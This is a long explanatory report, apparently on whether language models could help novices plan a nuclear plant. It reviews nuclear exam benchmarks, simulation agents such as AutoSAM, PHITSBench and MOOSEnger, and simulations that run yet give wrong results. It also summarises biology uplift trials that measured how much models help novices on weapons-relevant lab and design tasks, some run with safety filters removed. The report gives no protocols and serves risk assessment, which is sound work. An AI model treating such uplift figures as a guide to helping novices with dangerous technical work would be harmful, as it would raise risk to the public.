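| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79% | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 57% | 67% | 71% |
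| Mistral 7B | 38% | 3% | 52% | 35% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, scored highest overall, at about 79%. It was also clearly the best on numeric questions.

A model can score about 80% on true/false questions by knowing 60% of the answers and guessing the rest, because about half of its guesses will be right. Mistral 7B did worse than random guessing, which ignorance alone doesn't explain. It may have favoured one answer, or failed to put its answers in the exact format the scoring software required.

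The top four models, from two companies, also score oddly close together on these questions, all within about one percentage point of each other. They may lack the same knowledge, or the answer key may contain errors. If one answer in ten in the key were wrong, even a perfect model would score only 90%, and some of the questions came from a model that itself got just 76% right. Professional examiners write flawed questions too. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) reports an audit of 96 engineering fundamentals questions from reactor operators' examinations. Nine had flaws, though a flaw didn't always mean a wrong answer. A specialist could probably find out which explanation is right for NuclearQAv2 by checking the questions that all four models missed.

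The numeric scores are harder to interpret. The prompts told models to give a number without any reasoning, which is a strange way to test a calculation with several steps. Some models work through a problem in hidden text before answering, so the instruction probably lowered their scores less. This may partly explain why gpt-oss-120B beat GPT-5.4. The code printed with the paper also cuts off a numeric answer at the first full stop, which would turn 0.72 into 0. If the team ran that code unchanged, models lost marks for correct decimals.

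Some questions are also incomplete. One is how many kilograms of natural uranium it takes to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that accounts for most of the fission in a typical reactor. The expected answer is 200, but the amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't give. If the plant left none, about 140 kg would be enough, and the test would mark that answer wrong.

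The 15% tolerance is reasonable for textbook exercises, where people use slightly different constants, but it is too loose for a safety analysis. Suppose the true dose at the edge of a plant's exclusion area is 27 rem and a model calculates 24. The answer is 11% off, so it would count as correct, but it would make the plant appear to meet the NRC's 25 rem limit when it actually exceeds it.

The printed code names GPT-J-6B as the judge for the short answers. This 2021 model is smaller than any of the open models it marked. It received the two answers without the question, and its instructions called for some shared wording, so it could have rejected a correct synonym. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of judge may affect the scores and that its verdicts should be compared with those of experts.

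Most of these problems would make the models' scores too low, but one may have raised them. The textbook dates from the 1970s, and its exercises, perhaps with solutions, could well have been in the models' training data. The 79% is therefore a rough estimate of how well these models know the material in an introductory course.

### The reactor operators' examination

For over 30 years, anyone who wanted to operate an American power reactor first had to score at least 80% on an NRC exam of 50 multiple-choice questions about components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. The NRC gave the last of these exams in September 2021 and has published the old ones, so they are a convenient way to test models against a pass mark that AI researchers didn't set.

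In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that runs on a single workstation. They chose it because nuclear companies often can't send plant documents to an outside provider. They gave it all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors, which keep the water in the core liquid, and seven for boiling water reactors, which let it turn to steam. The public copies leave out three questions, so there were 697 in total.

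As downloaded, the model got 51.94% of the questions right, about twice what guessing would give, and passed none of the 14 papers. Retrieval from the Department of Energy's Fundamentals Handbooks raised the score to between 62% and 65%, but the model still passed none. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) helped more. The examples were 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 75.61%, and the model passed four papers. With both fine-tuning and retrieval, it scored 79.77% and passed eight.

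The team also varied how they cut the handbooks into passages and tried including retrieved passages in the training. These changes mostly moved the score by about two points, which could be chance because the team trained each version only once.

Most of each examination came from the same question banks as the training questions, so the model may have seen the questions before. Hwang and colleagues removed every training question whose wording matched an examination question, but close variants remained. When they dropped the 93 examination questions that might have had a close variant in the training set, the best score hardly changed (79.80%), so near-copies probably don't explain the result.

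### Why 79.77% fails so many papers

A model that averages close to the pass mark will fail many exam papers because each paper is short. If it has a 79.77% chance of getting each question right, it will average about 40 correct answers out of 50, the number needed to pass, but its score will typically vary by nearly three questions from paper to paper. Assuming the questions are independent, it would pass about 57% of the time, or roughly eight papers in 14, which matches the actual result. To pass 19 papers out of 20, it would have to average about 87%.

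A higher average can go with fewer passes. On pressurised water reactors, the best version averaged 80.23%, just above the pass mark, but passed only three of seven exam papers. It passed five on boiling water reactors but averaged 79.31%, because it scored only 68% on the 2015 paper.

Before fine-tuning, the model did only slightly worse on that paper than on the other boiling water reactor papers, but afterwards it scored more than 11 points below its own average there. Hwang and colleagues think the training questions covered the paper's topics poorly. They warn that a model in use wouldn't show less confidence on a topic missing from its training. Someone who had seen it do well on five other papers would have had no sign that it would do worse on this one.

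Questions with diagrams were also a weak point. The best version answered 83% of the text-only questions correctly, but only 68% of the 136 that came with a figure. Before fine-tuning, the model did better on questions with figures (71%) than on text-only ones (47%). Nobody has explained this reversal, which makes the starting score of 52% a little suspect. The weakness with diagrams matters for planning a plant because much of the design exists as piping diagrams and system schematics.

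### How people did on the same examination

People did much better. According to the NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations for Reactor Operators*, about 13,000 people have taken the exam, scoring around 91% on average, and around 96% passed. But 40 of the 50 questions on each exam came straight from the public question banks, and people got 94% to 95% of those right. On the five newly written questions, they scored only in the low to mid 70s.

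The 11-point gap between the model and the average candidate is hard to interpret because human candidates could study the exact questions in advance, while Hwang and colleagues had removed them from the model's training data. The gap might be much smaller on questions that were new to everyone. No one has compared scores on those questions alone, and they may be harder for reasons other than being new.

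Passing the fundamentals examination only made a candidate eligible for an examination at their own plant, and a licence also requires an operating test from the NRC. The fundamentals paper has no questions on emergency procedures or on a particular plant's technical specifications, and a textbook answer can be wrong at a given plant. The NRC describes a question from the test bank about what a thermocouple, a temperature sensor, would show in the control room if its circuit broke. One plant used the question in its own examination, and the examiners then learned that the thermocouples there had a more complex circuit and behaved differently.

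Designing a reactor takes different skills from operating one. An operator has to know what happens when a pump loses suction, while a designer has to choose the pump, calculate how much water it must deliver after an accident and justify that figure to a regulator. A high score on the operators' exam would show that a model knows the vocabulary and basic physics a designer starts from. A low score is more informative, because a model that gets half of these questions wrong is unlikely to design a cooling system well.

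An ordinary user also wouldn't get the fine-tuned version. Someone who downloads Gemma and attaches the handbooks would have roughly the setup that scored 62% to 65%. A leading subscription chatbot would probably do better, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Longer answers and newer models

Neither test has results for the strongest models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published scores for them on any other nuclear test. These models would probably score higher. The closest results are for 2025 models, on tasks a little more like drafting than multiple-choice questions are.

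Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, gave four commercial models retrieval access to an International Atomic Energy Agency safety standard and asked them 220 questions about it. A model earned a full point for citing the right sub-clause and half a point for citing the right requirement but the wrong sub-clause. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 0.62, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.46. Models from different companies used different search components, and GPT-5.2's scored lowest on a separate search benchmark, so the ranking doesn't reflect the models alone. Even with the document available, the models often cited the wrong part of it. Such errors in a safety analysis report would create a lot of extra work for reviewers, who follow the references.

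Models also do worse when they have to write an answer instead of picking one. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, had 94 specialists write and review questions across 35 areas of power engineering. When EPRI turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, scores fell by 21% to 36%. In December 2025 EPRI warned that accuracy on open-ended questions could be below 50% in some cases, the American Public Power Association reported. GPT-5 had the top score at that point, according to *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025). EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which the institute keeps updating, reports that web search helps only slightly and that accuracy drops on expert-level questions. These questions cover the whole power sector, so they are only indirect evidence about reactors. But a request for plans is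 very open-ended, so multiple-choice scores overstate how well a model would handle it.

### From single answers to a whole plan

Even a model much better than any of these would have trouble with a long plan, because errors accumulate. Suppose a plan depends on 100 facts and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the plan, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 facts, it is about 1 in 23,000.

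Both assumptions are unrealistic. Errors in a plan tend to cluster, since a wrong power rating, for example, makes every number calculated from it wrong. If the model's average accuracy stays at 99%, this clustering makes a completely correct plan more likely than 37%, but a plan that contains an error will usually contain several. Some errors are also harmless. A slightly wrong turbine efficiency would throw off the plan's financial estimates, while a wrong figure for the heat left in the core after shutdown could invalidate the whole safety case.

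When a model writes and runs simulations, a program can do some of the checking. The rest depends on who reads the plan. In a made-up example, if a specialist caught and corrected nine errors in ten, the chance of getting all 100 facts right would rise from 37% to about 90%. If a novice caught one in ten, it would rise to about 40%. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gets little benefit from rereading the plan.

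## How models perform on simulation and design tasks

An exam tests what a model knows, but designers have to calculate many of the numbers in a reactor's plans with simulation programs rather than look them up. A language model can leave the physics calculations to such a program, but it has to describe the reactor correctly, and somebody still has to judge whether the result makes sense.

### Why reactor design depends on simulation

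Reactor designers mainly simulate neutrons, heat and structures. A neutron calculation shows where atoms split in the core, and so where heat is produced. A thermal-hydraulic calculation shows how the coolant carries the heat away and how hot the fuel gets. A structural calculation shows how the metal expands, bends and bears loads at those temperatures.

The result of each calculation affects the others. Hotter uranium fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, which lowers the power and therefore the temperature. In a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, the metal duct around a bundle of fuel rods bends if one side gets hotter than the other, which moves the fuel and changes the chain reaction. Designers pass results back and forth between the calculations until the numbers stop changing. If they make the core more powerful or a pump smaller, they have to repeat the process.

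A simple version of the link between temperature and the chain reaction is:

ρ = ρ₀ + α(T − T₀)

Here ρ is the reactivity, which is zero when the chain reaction is steady and positive when it is growing. T is the fuel temperature, ρ₀ is the reactivity at a starting temperature T₀, and α is the change in reactivity per degree. With an invented α of −0.00002, a rise of 100 degrees lowers the reactivity by 0.002, which tends to slow the chain reaction. If someone leaves out the minus sign, the file is still valid and the program will run it, but the simulated reaction will speed up as the fuel heats.

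### From design data to a checked result

To simulate a reactor, an analyst first collects dimensions, materials, flow rates and operating conditions from reports, tables and drawings, then decides what to leave out, since no simulation includes every detail. The analyst writes the input file, runs the program, fixes any errors that stop it and checks the results, ideally against measurements or a second program. If the simulated reactor gets too hot, someone changes the design and the process is repeated. Collecting the data and writing the input file can take days or weeks for a single model, according to *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026).

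A language model can help at each of these steps, from reading the reports to revising the file after a failed run. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) lists reactor and shielding simulations among those for which agents already write the files, run them and process the output. Agents are probably best suited to fixing a file that crashes, because the program reports what went wrong, but it gives no error message if the file leaves out an important pipe.

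### Getting the data out of documents

AutoSAM is an agent that writes input files for SAM, an Argonne National Laboratory program that simulates flow and heat in advanced reactors. The NRC uses SAM in its licensing work. The program isn't open source, so language models' training data probably contains little about it. To compensate, Abulawi and colleagues gave the agent written instructions about SAM's files, retrieval from the program's manuals, and seven tools for jobs such as reading PDFs, diagrams and spreadsheets.

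When AutoSAM works from reports and diagrams, it first writes an intermediate file that lists the values it found and their sources, and labels any values it had to assume. A person can correct this list before the agent turns it into an input file. This step would be very useful to a specialist. A novice could see that a value was assumed but often would not know whether it was reasonable.

The team tried four cases. The simplest was a one-metre pipe of flowing sodium with no heat added, and the temperature was the same at both ends, as expected. In the next, the coolant entering a fuel channel got 100 degrees hotter over ten seconds, and the reactivity fell as the fuel warmed, as it should. All the data for these two cases came from spreadsheets, with 30 values for the pipe and 49 for the channel.

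The other two were closer to real work. The first was the core of the Advanced Burner Test Reactor, a conceptual sodium-cooled design, which the agent modelled as five parallel channels. The second was the primary loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran in Tennessee in the 1960s. The agent had to find the data in PDFs and diagrams. It extracted 45 of the 51 items (88%) it needed from the PDF text and all 37 from the diagrams.

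All four simulations ran, but with human help. For the molten salt loop, the user supplied missing data such as component dimensions and pump specifications. A person also ran SAM and passed the error messages back to the agent. In the sodium reactor case, the agent traced high pressure to a wrong value for flow resistance after a user raised concerns about the pressure.

Abulawi and colleagues judged the results mainly by their trends, such as whether the salt in the molten salt loop warmed in the core and cooled in the heat exchanger. This is a fairly weak test, because wrong inputs can still produce the right trend. In steady operation, the temperature rise across the core equals the power divided by the product of the salt's mass flow and specific heat. If the agent had entered half the true flow, the temperature rise would have doubled, but the salt would still have warmed in the core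 and cooled in the exchanger. The simulations also ran despite the six items the agent missed.

The perfect score on diagrams probably won't carry over to drawings of a real plant. The molten salt diagram was a simple loop with labelled parts and coordinates at the corners. On *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of reading large engineering drawings, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged about 53%, with 59% on mechanical drawings and 49% on architectural ones.

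### Writing a simulation from a description

The program PHITS simulates how radiation travels through materials, such as the shielding around a reactor. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) turns the program's official examples into 282 tasks. In 65, the model edits a working input file. In 131, it repairs a broken file using the error message. In the remaining 86, it writes the whole file from only a description in words.

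They ran each file and compared its results with a reference simulation. For a file written from scratch, half the score depended on whether it ran and half on how well its results matched. A task counted as solved if it scored at least 0.95, so a file written from scratch had to run and score at least 0.9 on the match.

GPT-5.4 did much better when it had a file to start from than when it had to write one from scratch. Without any help, it solved 95% of the edits and 70% of the repairs. Giving it the manual and a catalogue of rules raised its repair rate to 89%.

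| What GPT-5.4 had | New simulations solved, out of 86 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| The description only | 0 | $0.01 |
| The manual | 28 (33%) | $0.18 |
| The manual and the catalogue | 49 (57%) | $0.20 |
| Both, in a custom team of agents that could run PHITS | 57 (66%) | $0.13 |
| Both, in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which could also run PHITS | 63 (73%) | $0.82 |

The catalogue has about 7,300 lines on keywords, default values and conflicting settings. A language model drafted it from the program's source code, and an expert then corrected and expanded it. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer with the same documents raised the number solved only from 49 to 52. GPT-5.4 mostly lacked information about PHITS, which isn't widely documented on the public web.

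These scores may be slightly too high because the tasks came from the official example library, which the team also consulted while building the catalogue. The catalogue may therefore work better on these tasks than on new problems. Ji and Boriskina also tried Codex on four standard physics problems from outside the benchmark, and three answers matched reference data. The fourth, on how quickly lead weakens a beam of gamma rays, was 14% too low because the simulation also counted scattered rays.

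MOOSEnger is Idaho National Laboratory's agent for MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. In *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant*, Abulawi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 200 prompts, 25 in each of eight families such as heat conduction, fluid flow and reactor meshes, which divide a reactor into small pieces for calculation. By itself, GPT-5.2 solved 10 (5%), nine of them diffusion problems. Gemma 4 31B, the open model from the reactor operators' examination, solved none.

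With MOOSEnger, GPT-5.2 solved 179 (90%) and Gemma solved 153 (76.5%). MOOSEnger lets the model search the documentation and read working examples. It also checks the draft for errors, sends back a diagnosis and stores lessons from earlier sessions. In one demonstration, the agent modelled the bending of a hot duct in a sodium-cooled reactor, fixing three errors and finishing in 86 seconds.

The 90% success rate probably reflects a more lenient standard than the PHITSBench scores. A prompt counted as solved if the simulation ran and matched the requested physics, geometry, conditions and outputs, but Abulawi and colleagues don't describe comparing the 200 sets of results with reference answers. Some prompts may also have resembled the working examples the agent could read.

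### Simulations that run and are wrong

An agent that can run PHITS finds the errors that crash a simulation, but it may miss those that only make the results wrong. When GPT-5.4 had the manual and the catalogue but couldn't run PHITS, 23 of its 86 new simulations crashed and 14 ran with wrong results. With the custom team of agents, which could run PHITS, only 4 crashed, but 25 ran with wrong results. The number of correct simulations rose only from 49 to 57, and the share with wrong results among those that ran rose from 22% to 30%.

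Most of these errors came from setting PHITS to record the wrong thing. One task was to count how often radiation ionised or excited atoms, but the agent left out a keyword, so PHITS counted nuclear reactions, its default. In four cases, the agents failed a task that the model had solved without them, because they changed a correct part of the file while dealing with an unrelated warning.

Models also make errors in simulation tasks outside nuclear engineering. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues asked 34 models to build simulations of machines such as pendulums, vehicles and robot arms. The main test had 50 types of machine, each with 20 sets of numbers. On average, the eight best open models failed to produce a working simulation in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but had errors in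 the physics or the motion.

For Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the study, 0.3% of simulations failed to run and 8.3% ran but had hidden errors. It failed about a third as often as the open models, but nearly all its failures were simulations that ran. The hidden-error rates somewhat overstate how often the models were wrong, because they include simulations that moved correctly but differed from the expert's version in some other way. Counting only wrong motion, the rate falls from 17.1% to 12.6% for the open models and from 8.3% to 3.6% for Claude.

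Experts also make errors that go unnoticed. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best commercial model exposed about as many mistakes in their task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself.

Machines with flexible parts were harder, since one bad part makes the whole assembly fail. Claude made 83% of the parts correctly but completed only 65% of the machines, and GPT-5.2 completed 60%. Many models misplaced a table by raising it only the height of its legs, even though its reference point was in the middle of the tabletop, so the feet ended up below the floor. Anyone could see that mistake in a picture, but a cooling pipe connected at the wrong height would be much harder for a novice to spot.

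Control engineers often use a program called Simulink to model how a system responds over time. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested six agents on building Simulink models. About 69% of the attempts produced a model that ran, but only 48% met the basic engineering requirements, so at least 30% of the models that ran did not meet them.

A hidden error in a simulation can make a design unsafe. Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*, gave general coding agents five PHITS tasks and ran each task ten times, with models that included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. One task was to find how thick a plastic shield around a neutron source must be to reduce the dose rate to 5 microsieverts an hour. Eight runs gave 29 cm. The other two gave 26 cm because they left out the gamma rays that the plastic gives off when it captures neutrons. A 26 cm shield would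 leave the dose rate above the limit, but both simulations finished normally and passed every automatic check.

Hidden errors are worse than crashes for a novice because nothing prompts the novice to look for them. A crashed program obviously hasn't produced an answer, and the error message helps an agent fix it. A simulation that runs gives a number and a graph even if the physics is wrong. A shielding specialist would probably ask about the gamma rays immediately, because they are a familiar problem with plastic shields. A novice might even trust the 26 cm result more than a chatbot's guess because a respected program calculated it.

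Sato and colleagues suggest two checks that a novice could make without expertise: repeating the task several times to look for disagreements, and asking a second agent to review the file. In the shielding task, ten runs would have exposed the problem, and the majority was right. But in another task, two of the ten runs estimated a detector's count rate at about 8 a second, while the others got around 24. Someone who ran the task only twice and got those two results would have seen good agreement on a value too low by a factor of three.

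The explanation was that the two runs had placed the radiation source exactly on the surface of a metal shell, which can make PHITS misidentify where the source is. The agents had the PHITS manual, which warns about this, but neither found the warning.

### How much the specialists' tools contribute

Gemma with MOOSEnger's retrieval, checking and repair tools did far better than GPT-5.2 without them. Abulawi and colleagues attribute the overwhelming majority of the system's ability to produce working simulations to these tools rather than to the choice of model. But the tools only work with a model able to use them, and both models they tried were fairly capable. The comparison also removed all the tools at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.

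PHITSBench is more informative because it added the help in stages. The manual accounted for the first 28 solved tasks and the catalogue for another 21. Being able to run the program added 8 with the specialists' custom agents and 14 with Codex, a general product not designed for PHITS. Codex had more reasoning time and unlimited attempts, so the comparison wasn't even. The specialists' most valuable contribution was probably the catalogue, since the manual already existed and Codex did better than their agents.

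It isn't clear whether a general agent of late 2026 could write such a catalogue itself. A language model wrote the first draft, but Ji and Boriskina didn't test that draft without the expert's corrections, so we don't know how much the corrections helped. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about specialised agents for computer-aided engineering (CAE). It cites studies in which one strong agent in a general coding tool did at least as well as elaborate teams of agents on programming and fluid-flow tasks.

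Sato's team also found that current agents can add custom code to PHITS and rebuild the program, not just write input files. Two of the five tasks required this, and the agents succeeded in all ten runs. One of these tasks, estimating DNA damage from radiation, would previously have been feasible only for advanced users. However, the developers had given the agents a lot of help. They had converted the manuals and lectures into searchable text, written rules and warnings, and refined the prompts after failed trials. Every prompt also named an example to start from.

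For open-source programs such as MOOSE and OpenMC, a strong general agent could probably assemble much of this by itself, since the source code, manuals and working examples are public. Codex costs less than a dollar per task, so money wouldn't be much of an obstacle. For SAM or an export-controlled program such as MCNP, the user would first need legal access.

Experienced users' tacit knowledge, such as which quantity to record for a given purpose, would be the hardest thing to collect. Most of the custom agents' remaining errors on PHITSBench involved this kind of knowledge, and Ji and Boriskina propose collecting a few thousand examples from experts to teach it to models. An agent can also build its own list of warnings, as in Sato's set-up, but only after somebody has recognised the mistake.

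### Rebuilding a known reactor and designing a new one

AutoSAM's two reactor cases started from reactors that other people had designed, so the agent had to find the size of the core and the flow of the coolant rather than choose them. Choosing them requires a designer to make trade-offs. A larger core, for instance, is easier to cool but needs a larger and more expensive vessel. The designer also has no reference answer to compare the result with.

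Models do much better on problems with a set answer than on design. In the results of *EngTrace* (2025), which now include newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 got 99% of the final answers right in both chemical and geotechnical engineering. There seems to be no comparable test of reactor design, but there are some in other fields.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields. Each task has specifications that many different designs can meet. The model submits a design, and a simulation or test program checks it. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall pass rate, at 34%, while GPT-4o passed 16%.

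| Field | Tasks | Best pass rate of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 69% |
| Structures | 13 | 50% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 47% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 38% |
| Control systems | 18 | 36% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 29% |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% |

The fields most relevant to a reactor are structures, control and mechanical systems, but some fields have as few as seven tasks, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The results are also for 2025 models. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports overall EngDesign scores between 49 and 71 for GPT-5.2, depending on the set-up and the selection of tasks. Those scores may not measure quite the same thing as o3's 34%, but they suggest that models have improved a lot since then.

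Newer agents still struggle to use professional engineering software. In *EngiWorld* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored highest in computer-aided design, at 45.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.5 on engineering simulation, somewhat behind Claude. No model scored above 12.5 on preparing parts for manufacture.

A novice would probably get furthest by modifying an existing reactor model, because GPT-5.4 was much better at editing files than at writing them. Some models are available, for example in the Virtual Test Bed, a library of reference reactor models from which the MOOSEnger team took its bending duct. With such a model, copying a known design is more useful than it would be with documents alone, because if the novice raises the core's power, an agent can change the input file and rerun the calculations.

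The novice still has to know which calculations to repeat. More power means more heat in normal operation, after shutdown, and during accidents such as a pump failure or a pipe break. If the novice asks only whether the core stays cool at the higher power, the agent might simulate normal operation and correctly report that the core stays cool, but never simulate a pump failure.

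## Experiments comparing novices with and without a language model

Controlled trials compare people who have a language model with people who have only ordinary internet search. Unlike tests of models alone, these trials include users, and whether anyone notices that a simulation left out a pump failure depends on the user.

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing how well novices plan a nuclear plant with and without a language model. A search of research preprints turns up two biology studies instead, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial for other infrastructure, such as dams or power grids. The Amazon study that Gupta and colleagues report had a nuclear group, but it was about misuse, so its participants weren't trying to satisfy a safety regulator.

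The closest evidence therefore comes from biology, where worries about weapons have prompted several trials. If anything from these trials applies to a power plant, it is how untrained people use a model on a hard technical task.

### Two trials from early 2024

RAND asked 15 small teams to write plans for a biological attack, some using a language model and the web, the rest using the web alone. Experts scored how workable the plans were. In a comparison of past trials, Gupta and colleagues list RAND's result as no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The teams used public chatbots, which refused some of their requests.

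OpenAI reduced refusals by using a research version of GPT-4. The company tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology, and half of each group had the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 people in each subgroup, the study could easily have missed a modest real gain.

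These two trials are now mostly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's trials that year also found larger gains than the 2024 studies. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written without it, and those written with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

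### Answers on a screen

Two studies that came out in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report the larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Scale AI, a company that tests language models and supplies data for training them, ran that study with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats.

The 57 novices were in two cohorts. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. Each usually did one long coding task, either with models or without.

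The tasks came from eight biology benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models could switch between several, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the probability:

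odds = p / (1 − p)

Adjusted for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one. The risk ratio is therefore closer to 3.5 than to 4.16, and the difference is about 12 percentage points. This is a large gain, but people with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Scores were low partly because the marking was strict. In several question sets, people had to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten and none of the false ones, so random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 16. On a test of virology troubleshooting, people with only the internet scored 5%, little better than guessing, and people with models scored 28%. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 10% and 41%.

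Specialists had also taken four of the tests, and novices with models outscored them on three. The novices scored 28% to the specialists' 22% on troubleshooting and 41% to 31% on pathogens, but 25% to 33% on molecular biology. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and weren't allowed language models or help from colleagues, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot can replace a specialist who also has one.

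On most of the tests, the models scored higher alone than the novices did using them. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, about twice the score of the novices using them. Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio, which divides the pair's score by the better partner's, would be about 0.5. Many of these novices were evidently overruling correct answers, failing to ask for them or choosing a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

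The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where people with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence that novices improve on the model alone, because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted online in full. The team ended data collection on that test early for this reason.

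Language models gave no measurable advantage on one long virology design task. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the published paper describing the method, so they had to interpret a source but not find it. That may explain the result, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

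Novices were also far too confident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time. More than four in five of those with models tried to verify the models' answers, but the group was still overconfident.

The study is a limited measure of novices in general. Only ten people answered all the question sets, so individual habits could have affected the results a lot. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, unlike most ordinary users.

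### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the other study in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices each spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. Most were undergraduates. About half studied biology-related subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

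The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before finding out which group they were in.

The novices had to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and work out which equipment to use. They could try as often as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for help, even on a forum. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

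The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
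| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people with only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four with models. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

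The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it probably rules out a very large effect.

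People with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split the four harder tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of assembling DNA. Those with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. The models seem to have helped most at the start, when people had to find a method and work out what materials it needed.

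Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%, though they also greatly overestimated how much models would help. The virologists may have found it hard to imagine not knowing their subject. Nuclear engineers could easily make the same mistake when guessing how far a novice would get with a chatbot.

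### Why the results differ

The models don't explain much of the difference. Both studies used mid-2025 models from the same three companies, and o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 were available in both. The laboratory participants even had GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

Some of the difference comes from comparing a risk ratio with an odds ratio. Because 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8, even if everyone with a model had succeeded, whereas odds ratios have no upper limit. The odds ratio for growing cells works out to about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the screen study, so a clear gap remains when both results are on the same scale.

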